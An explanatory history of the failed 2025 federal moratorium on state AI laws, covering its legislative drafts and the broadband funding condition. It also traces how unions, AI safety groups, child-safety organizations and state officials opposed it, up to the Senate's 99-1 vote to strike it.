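# Unions and AI safety groups in the 2025 fight against federal preemption of state AI laws

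## What the moratorium would have done to state AI laws

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped every state from enforcing most of its laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Both sides called this provision the moratorium. Labor unions opposed it, as did AI safety groups, whose main concerns include severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, along with consumer and child-safety organizations and state officials of both parties. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Its drafters rewrote it several times in the seven weeks between its first appearance and that vote, and the changes affected who stood to lose by it.

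A federal law preempts state law when it overrides state law on the same subject. Preemption mattered for AI in 2025 because Congress had passed no general AI law and states had begun to pass their own. Two kinds of state law matter most to unions and AI safety groups. Workplace AI laws govern how employers use AI to hire, monitor, schedule, discipline or replace workers. Frontier AI laws govern the developers of the most capable models and typically require safety plans, testing or incident reports.

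An ordinary bill to preempt state AI laws would have needed 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for budget measures, needs only a simple majority, but under the Byrd rule any senator can object to a provision that has no real budgetary effect. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's official adviser on procedure, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. The vice president can overrule the parliamentarian, but the Transparency Coalition, in its *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), noted that this had not happened in 50 years. To pass through reconciliation, the ban on state laws therefore had to qualify as a matter of federal spending.

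### The House text

Section 43201 of the House bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI, and subsection (c) added the moratorium. The first draft, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The House voted 215 to 214 to pass a slightly different wording, which covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" such systems "entered into interstate commerce". IAPP reported in *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* that this version exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

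The term that mattered most to workers was "automated decision system", which the bill defined as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". Software that ranks job applicants or flags a warehouse worker as slow easily fits that definition. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's definition of "artificial intelligence", which the Senate drafters kept, was broad enough to cover even automatic telephone dialers. Arkansas has restricted the use of such dialers in telemarketing since 1981, according to her committee release, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

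The moratorium would have had narrow exceptions. A state could have kept a law whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it. It could also have applied a general law to AI, provided the law treated AI the same way as other systems doing a comparable job. It could not have imposed design, documentation or liability requirements specifically on AI. Because the moratorium banned only enforcement, a legislature could still have passed such a law, but the state could not have enforced it until the ten years ran out.

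### The Senate text and the broadband money

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, expected the House version to fail the Byrd rule. On June 5 he released a new version that moved the moratorium into the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states federal grants to extend internet access. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the text. His version added $500 million to BEAD and denied program money to any state that enforced AI laws during the ten years. Cruz loosened the exception for "a generally applicable law" by dropping the requirement of equal treatment and naming common law, the law that judges make, as an example. But he left out the House's exception for criminal penalties.

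Cruz's committee presented the moratorium as a condition on a grant. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objected that the operative sentence in the June 5 draft barred every eligible state from enforcing its AI laws, even if it took no money. That was a fair reading, and later drafts limited the ban to states that accepted the new funds.

The dispute over how much money was at stake lasted longer. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee replied in a memo that the Commerce Department could take back all $42.45 billion that BEAD had already committed to the states, and attach the moratorium when it paid the money out again. According to Axios in *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025), Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, made the same argument about the next draft,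 which the parliamentarian had approved and which called the ban a "temporary pause".

The legal case for this reading came from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organization. In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) granted that most of the new clauses applied only to new money. But a clause on "deobligation", the withdrawal of grants already promised, let Commerce take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium. The clause did not limit these to funds from a particular date or appropriation, so a state that accepted any part of the $500 million and later broke the terms, even by accident, could lose its whole BEAD grant. Bullock and Arnold also argued that the moratorium could reach states that refused the new money. Commerce could withdraw an old grant for poor performance, and the moratorium would bind the state when it applied to get the grant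 back.

The parliamentarian reopened the matter in late June. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the revised text made clear that a state risked its existing grant only if it took some of the new money. Cantwell still argued, as Neenan reported in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had to approve each state's spending plan, could refuse approval until the state accepted the new funds. Cruz's office replied that participation was voluntary. Cruz had the stronger case on the wording of the final text, but Cantwell feared how Lutnick might use a power he held anyway. Lutnick had publicly backed the pause, as Axios noted in *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025). A state that took part of the $500 million would still have risked its share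 of $42.45 billion, which Cruz's committee did not mention in its fact sheet. The temptation also varied widely by state. Obsolete calculated that Montana's BEAD grant equaled 22 percent of its state budget, and New York's 0.3 percent.

A state might have faced lawsuits from AI companies as well as the loss of a grant. Courts have let companies sue to block state rules under similarly worded federal statutes; LawAI's example was *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, a 1992 Supreme Court case on airline deregulation. Bullock and Arnold concluded that an AI company could probably have done the same without waiting for Commerce to act. In a separate memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), they argued that this created a problem under the Byrd rule, since a right for outsiders to sue is not a necessary condition of a grant between Washington and a state. They wrote that the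 drafters could have fixed the problem by making the denial or withdrawal of the new BEAD money the only penalty.

### The Blackburn–Cruz amendment

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect recording artists and children. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on amendment 2602, a compromise that collapsed within two days. *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, the text published by her office, cut the pause to five years. It also gave examples of generally applicable laws that states could keep enforcing, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But such a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems, and the amendment did not define that phrase.

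In *The AI Moratorium*, which LawAI published the same night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that the condition would probably undo the exemptions. Their test case was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices and likenesses from misuse by AI. The act clearly burdens AI disproportionately, because it is aimed almost entirely at AI systems and their output, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its cost. Arnold and Bullock thought the condition applied to every item on the list, not only the last one, common law, because a comma separates the condition from the list and because common law is so general that it would hardly ever burden AI in particular. Even if a court disagreed, companies would litigate the point. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, read the amendment in much the same way. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, stressed in a statement on the Senate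 Commerce Committee's website that even long-standing common-law doctrines would have to yield if they burdened technology companies too much.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, disagreed. He argued that the amendment widened the exception for generally applicable law, making the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, where he expected states to stretch the exception until they were regulating AI under another name.

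The two sides were partly discussing different steps. A law had to count as generally applicable before its burden mattered, and Chilson had a point about this first step. Tennessee would have struggled to describe a statute about AI voice cloning as general under the June 5 text, whereas the amendment named that subject. But the statute would still have had to pass the burden test, and LawAI's argument about that test is hard to answer. Laws that were already plainly general came out worse, because they had faced no such test until June 29. Arnold and Bullock gave facial recognition and data protection laws as examples.

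### Three laws under the three versions

Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, then due to take effect on February 1, 2026, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against discriminatory results, including in hiring. New York's RAISE Act, still a bill after both chambers of the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers of powerful models to test them for safety and assess their risks. The table compares both with the ELVIS Act.

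| | House text | Senate text of June 5 | Blackburn–Cruz amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's discrimination law | Unenforceable for ten years, since its duties apply to AI alone | The same | Unenforceable for five years if Colorado took the new money |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Probably unenforceable, except where a violation is a crime | Probably unenforceable, with no exception for crimes | On the list of examples, but subject to the burden test if Tennessee took the new money |
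| New York's RAISE Act | Unenforceable for ten years, even if the governor signed it | The same | Unenforceable for five years if New York took the new money |

Thierer counted civil rights law among the generally applicable laws that the moratorium left alone, so a rejected job applicant in Colorado could still have sued an employer for discrimination. But the moratorium would have blocked the state's requirement to guard against discrimination beforehand. Existing law offered less to supporters of New York's RAISE Act, because a negligence suit comes after the harm, and a frontier AI law is meant to make developers look for catastrophic risks before anything happens. New York could at least have turned down the money at little cost.

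Unions, musicians and AI safety groups wanted quite different laws, but a single clause would have suspended all of them. No draft distinguished hiring algorithms from cloned voices or frontier models. Only the amendment offered any group separate treatment. It did so for artists and parents, on terms that LawAI expected to fail in court, but not for workers or people worried about catastrophic risk.

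### The case for the moratorium

Thierer had floated the idea of a moratorium in 2024. According to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, his model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred certain state and local taxes on internet transactions while online commerce was young. Supporters argued that AI services inherently cross state lines, and that a company that had to satisfy fifty legislatures would spend money on compliance that it could have spent on its product. Small companies, they said, would suffer most. Chilson pointed out that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI. Thierer warned of "over 1,000 AI-related laws" and of American firms falling behind China's. Most of the thousand were bills that had not become law. Reason, which was sympathetic to the moratorium, put the number of laws in force at nearly 100.

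The moratorium's main champions in Congress were Cruz in the Senate and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, in the House. Obsolete identified Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as its most aggressive corporate backers, and cited a *Financial Times* report that a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was also pressing for it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, publicly supported preemption. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some regulation was still necessary but that a patchwork across the states "would probably be a real mess".

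Opponents answered the patchwork argument by saying that state laws differed but did not conflict, so a company could comply with the strictest. When Obsolete asked supporters for two state laws that required incompatible things, Chilson cited the 57 definitions and, when pressed, gave no example of a contradiction. The opponents' argument addresses conflict between laws better than it addresses the cost of compliance, since following the strictest of many laws is still expensive.

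The more damaging reply was that nothing would have replaced the state laws. When Congress overrode state rules on food labels in 1990 and on trucking in 1994, it set national ones. The 1998 precedent does not help much here, because blocking a state tax reduces revenue, while blocking a safety law leaves people without its protection. OpenAI and Google had asked the Trump administration for preemption together with a national framework, although OpenAI wanted a voluntary one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in *The New York Times* and warned that it would leave the country with "no national policy as a backstop". Obernolte had conceded the point in February, three months before the House voted, when he said, "We can't preempt something with nothing, so we need to give states that confidence."

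## The letters against the moratorium and who signed them

Opponents of the moratorium sent Congress at least 19 letters between May 15 and June 30, 2025. Unions and AI safety groups signed a few of them together, but most unions signed only with other unions, and the AI safety groups worked mainly with child-safety organizations and state legislators.

### The long lists

The main letter that both unions and AI safety groups signed was *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress. It went to the House on May 19, three days before the vote. The 142 entries on the letter's list of signatories included civil rights and consumer organizations, arts councils, environmental groups and a costume designers' guild. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode, a youth-led AI safety group, also signed.

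On June 25 Demand Progress sent the Senate a second letter under the same title. All the earlier signers remained, and the only new one was the Center for American Progress Action Fund. Most of the text was the same, but the signers added that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable" and called the link to broadband money "budgetary blackmail". They also expanded their May complaint that a company "making" a harmful system would be accountable to nobody. The new wording was "making or using", which also covers an employer that buys its hiring or monitoring software from another company.

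The AFL-CIO signed neither letter but sent its own to Congress. In May it sent the House its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* on behalf of 63 affiliated unions and 15 million workers. On June 18 the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to the Senate with 32 other labor organizations, including the Mine Workers and the NFL Players Association. The AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department counted only 29 of them in *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, so a few may have joined late.

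Civil rights organizations had their own letter that month. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate* had 60 signatures and dealt mostly with discrimination.

Child-safety groups joined last. On June 27 Encode led a letter with Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology. Encode AI (2025) announced the letter the next day, saying it came from more than 140 advocacy organizations. After Blackburn and Cruz published their amendment, Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI sent a new letter against it on June 30, with 134 signers.

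### How far the lists overlap

Six of the 32 organizations that signed with the AFL-CIO on June 18 also signed both Demand Progress letters. They were Actors' Equity, the American Federation of Musicians, the teachers' union AFT, the engineers' union IFPTE, National Nurses United and the Service Employees (SEIU). A few local and regional bodies signed although their national unions did not: Teamsters Local 70, the western council of the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), and the Alphabet Workers Union, a local of the Communications Workers of America (CWA).

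The CWA and the UFCW signed the Leadership Conference letter in their own names, as did SEIU. In total, eight of the 32 unions signed one of these letters with organizations outside the labor movement. The other 24, including the Auto Workers, the Steelworkers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, did not. No AI safety group signed the Leadership Conference letter, so only six of the 32 signed a letter that an AI safety group also signed.

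Even fewer of the unions on the AFL-CIO's list signed the last letters. Only the AFT signed on June 27, and only the AFT and IFPTE signed on June 30. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from advanced AI, signed on June 30 but does not appear on any earlier list of signatories.

| Date and organizer | Signers | Unions also on the June 18 letter | Encode, ARI or FLI | Main argument |
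|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 19, Demand Progress | 142 entries | Actors' Equity, AFT, Musicians, IFPTE, National Nurses United, SEIU | Encode, ARI | Companies would escape accountability for harm |
| June 18, AFL-CIO | AFL-CIO and 32 others | All | None | AI already harms workers in many occupations |
| June, Leadership Conference | 60 | CWA, SEIU, UFCW | None | States must be free to act against discrimination |
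| June 25, Demand Progress | 143 organizations | The six from May 19 | Encode, ARI | No version is acceptable, and the broadband condition makes it worse |
| June 27, Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media, Young People's Alliance | Over 140 | AFT | Encode | Children need protection from chatbots and deepfakes |
| June 30, Common Sense Media, Encode, Young People's Alliance, ARI | 134 | AFT, IFPTE | Encode, ARI, FLI | The burden test would undo the exemptions for children and artists |

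Haste may explain much of the low union count on the June 30 letter. The organizers had about a day to answer the amendment, and about 80 of their 134 signers had already signed the June 27 child-safety letter. Only 24 had signed the Demand Progress letter. Encode and Common Sense Media seem to have gone back to the groups they had just worked with, few of which were unions. The lists give no sign that any union refused to sign.

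A shared signature also doesn't prove much cooperation, since an organization can sign a letter that somebody else wrote. The campaigning around the letters is better evidence, and unions and AI safety groups mostly did it separately. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) lists five coordinators of a petition to the Senate, none of them a union: Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, ARI, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) produced its own video ad. After the vote, FLI's staff used *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* to thank state legislators, attorneys general, Republican governors, the child-safety coalition and a working group of faith leaders. They didn't thank any unions, although FLI had just praised the Senate for protecting "American jobs, families and lives".

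### Unions that wrote alone

The Teamsters, who are outside the AFL-CIO, ran a separate campaign. Their president, Sean O'Brien, wrote to senators on June 25, the same day as Demand Progress. Godoy (2025), in *Teamsters president urges Congress to scrap AI state law ban*, pointed out that O'Brien had spoken at the Republican National Convention the year before. That gave the union an opening to Republicans that few others had. In the letter, which the Dallas Express quoted at length, O'Brien objected above all to autonomous vehicles and the surveillance of workers.

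The Teamsters had a practical reason to care about state law. In Texas, Aurora was running trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody on board. Two bills that would have required a trained human operator in every autonomous vehicle died in the legislature. The union could try again in the next session, but under the House text such a law would probably have been unenforceable for ten years.

Writing for Fox News readers in *'Big, beautiful' bill could give a free pass for Big Tech*, O'Brien (2025) warned of the threat to jobs, appealed to states' rights, and asked senators to "improve the bill" by striking the moratorium. The union also set up a page, *Stop the Big Tech Power Grab*, where supporters could email their senators. The page named state laws that protect children from online exploitation and artists from the theft of their likeness, the same kinds of law that the child-safety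 coalition was defending.

The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), also outside the federation, was among the first to write. On May 15 its president, Olvera (2025), told senators that the bill would speed up automation without guardrails and "put our members out of a job". In the same letter, Olvera objected to a provision that would have let the government revoke nonprofits' tax exemptions on the grounds that they supported terrorism, which the union feared an administration could use against organized labor. In late June the ILWU's *URGENT* (2025) gave dockworkers a list of senators to phone and a short script.

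The NewsGuild, which represents journalists within the CWA, took a milder line. Its president, Schleuss (2025), wrote on June 26 that the union did not oppose the use of AI and had won more than three dozen contracts that cover it. Some limit how employers may use AI, and some set up joint labor-management committees to deal with problems as they come up. Schleuss offered these contracts as a model for the states, which could also try out different rules if Congress left them alone.

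### Shared arguments and missing ones

The AFL-CIO organized its letters around occupations. It described secret algorithms setting nurses' schedules and patient assignments, and employers monitoring warehouse workers in bathrooms and in private places outside work. It also described generative AI taking the work of performers and journalists, and federal employees losing their jobs to what the unions called "shoddy AI systems". In May the federation wrote of the harm AI could do "to workers". By June 18 the unions had changed this to "to workers and the broader public" and added a passage on AI replacing nurses' clinical judgment.

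In its May letter, the federation also attacked the House's exemption for laws with criminal penalties. It argued that states would have had to make any AI problem a crime in order to address it, and that ordinary people would have had no rights of their own to enforce. Both the exemption and the passage criticizing it were gone by June.

In both AFL-CIO letters, the unions argued, as AI safety groups often do, that it was hard to predict what AI systems would be capable of or what new harms they would cause within a year, let alone ten. They used this uncertainty to oppose the length of the ban. They did not describe a catastrophe, and their argument applies whether the unknown harm is a new way to monitor drivers or something far worse.

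Catastrophic harm appears once in the May 19 letter, near the end. The signers wrote that abuses of AI could range from automated decisions on rents to violations of civil rights, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and "the production of biological weapons". Their main examples were chatbots that had sexualized conversations with minors, biased decisions in health care, and deepfake pornography. Unions and civil rights groups do not seem to have pushed the AI safety groups to the margins, since labor issues got little more space. Hiring and employment appear in lists of affected areas, but the letter contains nothing about layoffs, schedules or the monitoring of workers. With 142 signers, Demand Progress had settled on harms that nearly all of them could readily endorse.

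The June 30 letter was narrower still. Its signers wrote about children, artists and consumers, and did not mention jobs. They also did not mention biological weapons or the loss of control over AI, although two AI safety groups had led the effort and a third had signed. Blackburn had negotiated exemptions for children and artists into the amendment, so the organizers probably chose this focus to show that those exemptions would fail. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* reproduced a passage in which they made the same point as LawAI, that many of these laws "burden AI systems by design".

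Unions made much the same legal argument on the same day, in separate letters. Calemine raised the AFL-CIO's objection about the common law in *Letter Supporting Amendment That Would Strike State-Level AI Regulation Ban*, calling the compromise "dangerously worse than the original" and giving fraud, invasion of privacy and negligence as examples. This time the federation listed no occupations. Writing for the Transportation Trades Department in *VOTE ALERT*, Regan (2025) objected that states and consumers would have to prove that a law did not unduly burden technology companies, which made the exceptions "nearly useless". Regan also shared Cantwell's fear of how the Commerce Secretary might use the broadband money. Only the longshore union still focused on jobs, with Olvera writing that AI was disrupting them in ports, warehouses, hospitals, hotels and the music industry.

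Calemine and Regan both asked senators to vote for amendment 2763, by Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, which would strike the moratorium. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organization, made the same request and warned that it would count the vote in its ratings of senators. The opponents knew of one another's work and quoted it, even where they had not planned it together. Cantwell's staff then collected the day's statements in a single release, which included the longshore union, the Writers Guild of America East, ARI and Common Sense Media. *How a ban on enforcing state AI regulation harms worker power*, a fact sheet from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, cited the letters from the AFL-CIO and the Leadership Conference, as well as a letter from state legislators that ARI had published.

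### State officials

State officials began to object before the House voted. On May 16, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general, including Kwame Raoul of Illinois, wrote to Congress, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL JOINS BIPARTISAN COALITION* (2025). They called the moratorium "irresponsible" and "wholly destructive", as quoted in StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*.

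A group of 260 state legislators, with at least one from every state, sent a letter opposing the moratorium on June 3. Brandon Guffey, a Republican representative from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democratic senator from South Dakota, led the group, which included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. They argued that states could respond to new problems faster than Congress, which had failed for years to act on privacy and social media. The National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws + Regulations* (2025) quotes their list of laws at risk, which includes rules on consumer transparency, government purchases of AI, patient protection and artists' rights. The legislators also wrote that "workers and creators face new challenges in an AI-integrated economy".

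AI safety groups played a large part in organizing this letter. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* lists Encode and ARI among the organizers, along with Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, and names no union among them. StateScoop later credited ARI with leading the effort. ARI then held a press conference for Republican state legislators on June 26, which MacKenzie (2025) advertised in *GOP State Leaders Urge Congress Not to Pass AI Law Moratorium*. The bipartisan letter was probably the most useful thing the AI safety groups organized, because a Republican senator could not easily dismiss 130 Republican legislators as opponents of the president's bill.

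ARI did not oppose all preemption. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed the legislators' letter but said there was "room for a debate on preemption of a targeted set of state AI laws" if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time, as MacKenzie reported in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Three weeks later ARI signed the Demand Progress letter that called every version of the moratorium unacceptable. This was consistent with Carson's position because the moratorium came with no framework. The AFL-CIO's letters did not suggest a similar compromise. A bill that preempted frontier AI laws in return for federal safety rules could therefore have divided signers who agreed in June.

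State privacy regulators also sent an objection on June 23, which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reproduces. On June 26 NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published a letter on behalf of states, cities and counties. On June 27 seventeen Republican governors asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the provision. The signers included Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Bill Lee of Tennessee, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act, and Greg Gianforte of Montana, whose state had an unusually large broadband grant at stake.

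The governors' letter undercut one of the better arguments for the moratorium. On June 9, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations had told the Senate that the moratorium would also help states that chose not to regulate AI. They reasoned that a company that wants to sell one product nationwide will build it to satisfy the strictest states, so people elsewhere live under rules their own legislatures never passed. Many of the seventeen states were the kind this argument was meant to win over, but their governors still preferred to keep their own powers. They cited Arkansas's laws on sexually explicit deepfakes and Utah's requirement that people be told when they are dealing with an AI.

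The opponents disagreed most about the rest of the bill. The governors praised it and wanted it passed without the moratorium. The AFL-CIO called the moratorium "one of many reasons to oppose" the bill, and the ACLU asked senators to vote against the whole package. The signers of the May 19 letter dealt with this by acknowledging other provisions "on which we will undoubtedly disagree with each other". The AFL-CIO objected to the whole bill in both its May letter and its June 18 letter, so no Republican governor could have signed either one.

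## How the Senate came to vote 99-1

The moratorium's opponents needed far fewer than 99 votes, because an amendment to strike it required only a simple majority. Democrats and the independents who sit with them held 47 seats, so if all 47 voted for the amendment, they needed four Republicans. With only three, the vote would tie and the amendment would fail. Two Democrats' amendments on other subjects failed 50 to 50 that same night, each with three Republican votes, according to the log of the Senate Press Gallery (2025).

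By the last week of June the opponents had roughly the four Republicans they needed. The Texas Tribune (2025) listed Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the most ardent Republican critics. Paul objected on principle to the federal government "telling the states what to do on any issue" (Privacy Daily, *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal*, 2025). Hawley vowed on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide, to strip the provision from the bill. PYMNTS (2025) reported that on June 25 he, Blackburn and Paul asked Majority Leader John Thune to drop it. John Cornyn of Texas worried about his state's new AI law but did not commit himself.

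That left the moratorium's opponents with no votes to spare. The Tribune thought that most Democrats, though not necessarily all, opposed it too, and any one of the four Republicans could save it by changing sides.

### From the deal to the roll call

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn did change sides. Her five-year compromise with Cruz appeared to protect the laws she cared about. She also thought it would improve the chances of her Kids Online Safety Act, which needed Cruz's help in committee, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

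Late that night LawAI published its analysis of why the exemptions would probably fail. On Monday several advocacy groups took the analysis to the Senate leadership, Transformer reported.

The right was organizing too. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Mike Davis, a conservative activist who runs the Article III Project, phoned Bannon at eight that morning. Both men then reportedly called Blackburn's office to change her mind. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that Davis had also told viewers on Bannon's show to phone their senators and reject an "AI amnesty".

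Blackburn withdrew on Monday night. She said that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed her child-safety bill and a federal privacy framework. She then joined Maria Cantwell on amendment 2814, which struck the section. Cruz had not given up, and told Punchbowl News that "the night is young", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. Diego Areas Munhoz, the reporter who got that answer, counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, one fewer than needed, but Davis replied that there were more.

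By four in the morning on July 1, the Senate had been voting on amendments to the budget bill for most of a day. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise was still first on Thune's list of upcoming amendments. Cruz called it up and withdrew it a few minutes later. His speech appears in the Congressional Record (2025) under June 30, the day the sitting began. He told the Senate that President Trump had called the deal terrific, that it "would have passed easily", and that "the other side backed out" a couple of hours earlier. He proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, in which senators call out together and the clerk records no names, because "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter".

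Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, which opened at 4:09 and closed at 4:24. Senators voted 99-1 to strike the moratorium, with Cruz voting to remove his own provision.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against, and his reason is unclear. Two days earlier he had announced that he would not run again, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Earlier on the night of the vote, he had joined all the other Republicans in backing a proposal on teachers' taxes, so some observers were wrong to suppose that he was opposing every amendment on principle.

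### Why the count overstates the opposition

Fifty-two Republicans voted to strike the moratorium, though only a handful of them had publicly criticized it beforehand. Neil Chilson, who had supported the moratorium, wrote after the vote that Blackburn's reversal had thrown Republican senators into chaos just before the vote on the whole budget bill. By his account, their leaders wanted a 100-0 result to unite the party, and partly to signal that the tally did not reflect the real division over the moratorium. Tillis, who had played little part in the dispute, cast the only vote against striking it. Chilson considered the outcome a very close win for the moratorium's opponents.

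Chilson had an obvious reason to make the defeat look narrow, but the circumstances support his main point. Tillis and Paul had already said they would vote against the budget bill, and The Washington Times (2025) calculated that the leaders could lose only one more Republican and still pass it. Susan Collins of Maine also voted no, and the bill passed at noon by 51 to 50 on the vice president's vote. The moratorium had become a danger to the bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that some conservatives were uneasy about voting for the package with the moratorium in it. In the House, which had passed its version by a single vote, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was saying that she would have voted no had she known about the provision.

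One detail of his account, the 100-0 vote, does not fit, because it would have needed a roll call and Cruz asked for a voice vote, which produces no count. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) describes the exchange as the official record does. Blackburn wanted the roll call. Perhaps the leaders had planned for either outcome, since the press gallery's list of possible roll calls, posted just before Cruz spoke, included Blackburn's amendment and had already dropped his. Cruz's remark about colleagues who would prefer not to vote is hard to reconcile with the idea that 99 senators were eager to condemn the moratorium. Once it was certain to lose, Republicans gained nothing by defending it on the record.

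The moratorium's opponents took the 99-1 vote at face value. MacKenzie, writing for ARI in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, called it a "landslide", and ARI's president, Brad Carson, concluded that freezing state laws without a serious replacement was "a political nonstarter". The Consumer Federation of America described the vote similarly in its *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025). Both organizations had campaigned against the moratorium and stood to gain if Congress believed it was hopeless. Carson may still have been right about a ten-year freeze with nothing in its place, but the roll call is poor evidence for that because senators never voted on the five-year version, which was the one with a chance of passing.

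With Blackburn's support, the compromise probably would have passed narrowly. Cruz said it would have passed easily, but he was explaining a defeat. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group on the other side, recalled that "the votes weren't there", but he was describing the early hours of Tuesday, after Blackburn had left. Had she stayed, the compromise would have faced three declared Republican opponents, one short of the number needed to defeat it. Collins may have been a fourth. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) named her as a sponsor of the amendment to strike, although the official record lists only Blackburn and Cantwell. If Collins would have voted to strike regardless of what Blackburn did, the compromise was in trouble from the start.

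### Who was decisive

Several groups have claimed or been given credit for the victory. The simplest explanation is that broad opposition wore the Senate down. Axios listed governors, state legislators, attorneys general, conservative pundits, faith groups, labor unions and more than 100 organizations for consumers and children among the opponents. The breadth of the opposition had practical effects before the final weekend. Axios reported that the parliamentarian looked at the text more closely when groups warned that states could lose their share of the full $42 billion in broadband money.

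Republican state officials have the best claim to the result within that coalition, because Blackburn herself gave them credit. On the Senate floor she spoke of protecting governors, legislators and attorneys general. A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) again cited the attorneys general and the 17 Republican governors. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, also wrote to Cornyn and Cruz asking them to remove the provision.

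But the order of events weakens this explanation. The attorneys general wrote in May and the governors, including Tennessee's, wrote on June 27. Blackburn still made her deal with Cruz two days later. The objections help explain why she opposed the moratorium in the first place, and why she could leave the deal without much risk at home, but something else must have led her to leave it between Sunday night and Monday night.

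The AI safety groups can point to LawAI's analysis, which appeared at the right moment and criticized the right clause. Blackburn's stated reason, that the language did not protect the people it was supposed to protect, matches LawAI's conclusion. Transformer thought she might not have changed her mind without the work of Encode, ARI, LawAI and others. ARI also took credit for helping to organize the advocacy groups and state legislators and for gathering over 25,000 petitions, but those measure effort rather than influence. Blackburn did not say in either of her explanations that she had read the analysis, and Common Sense Media and the unions were making a similar legal argument that Monday.

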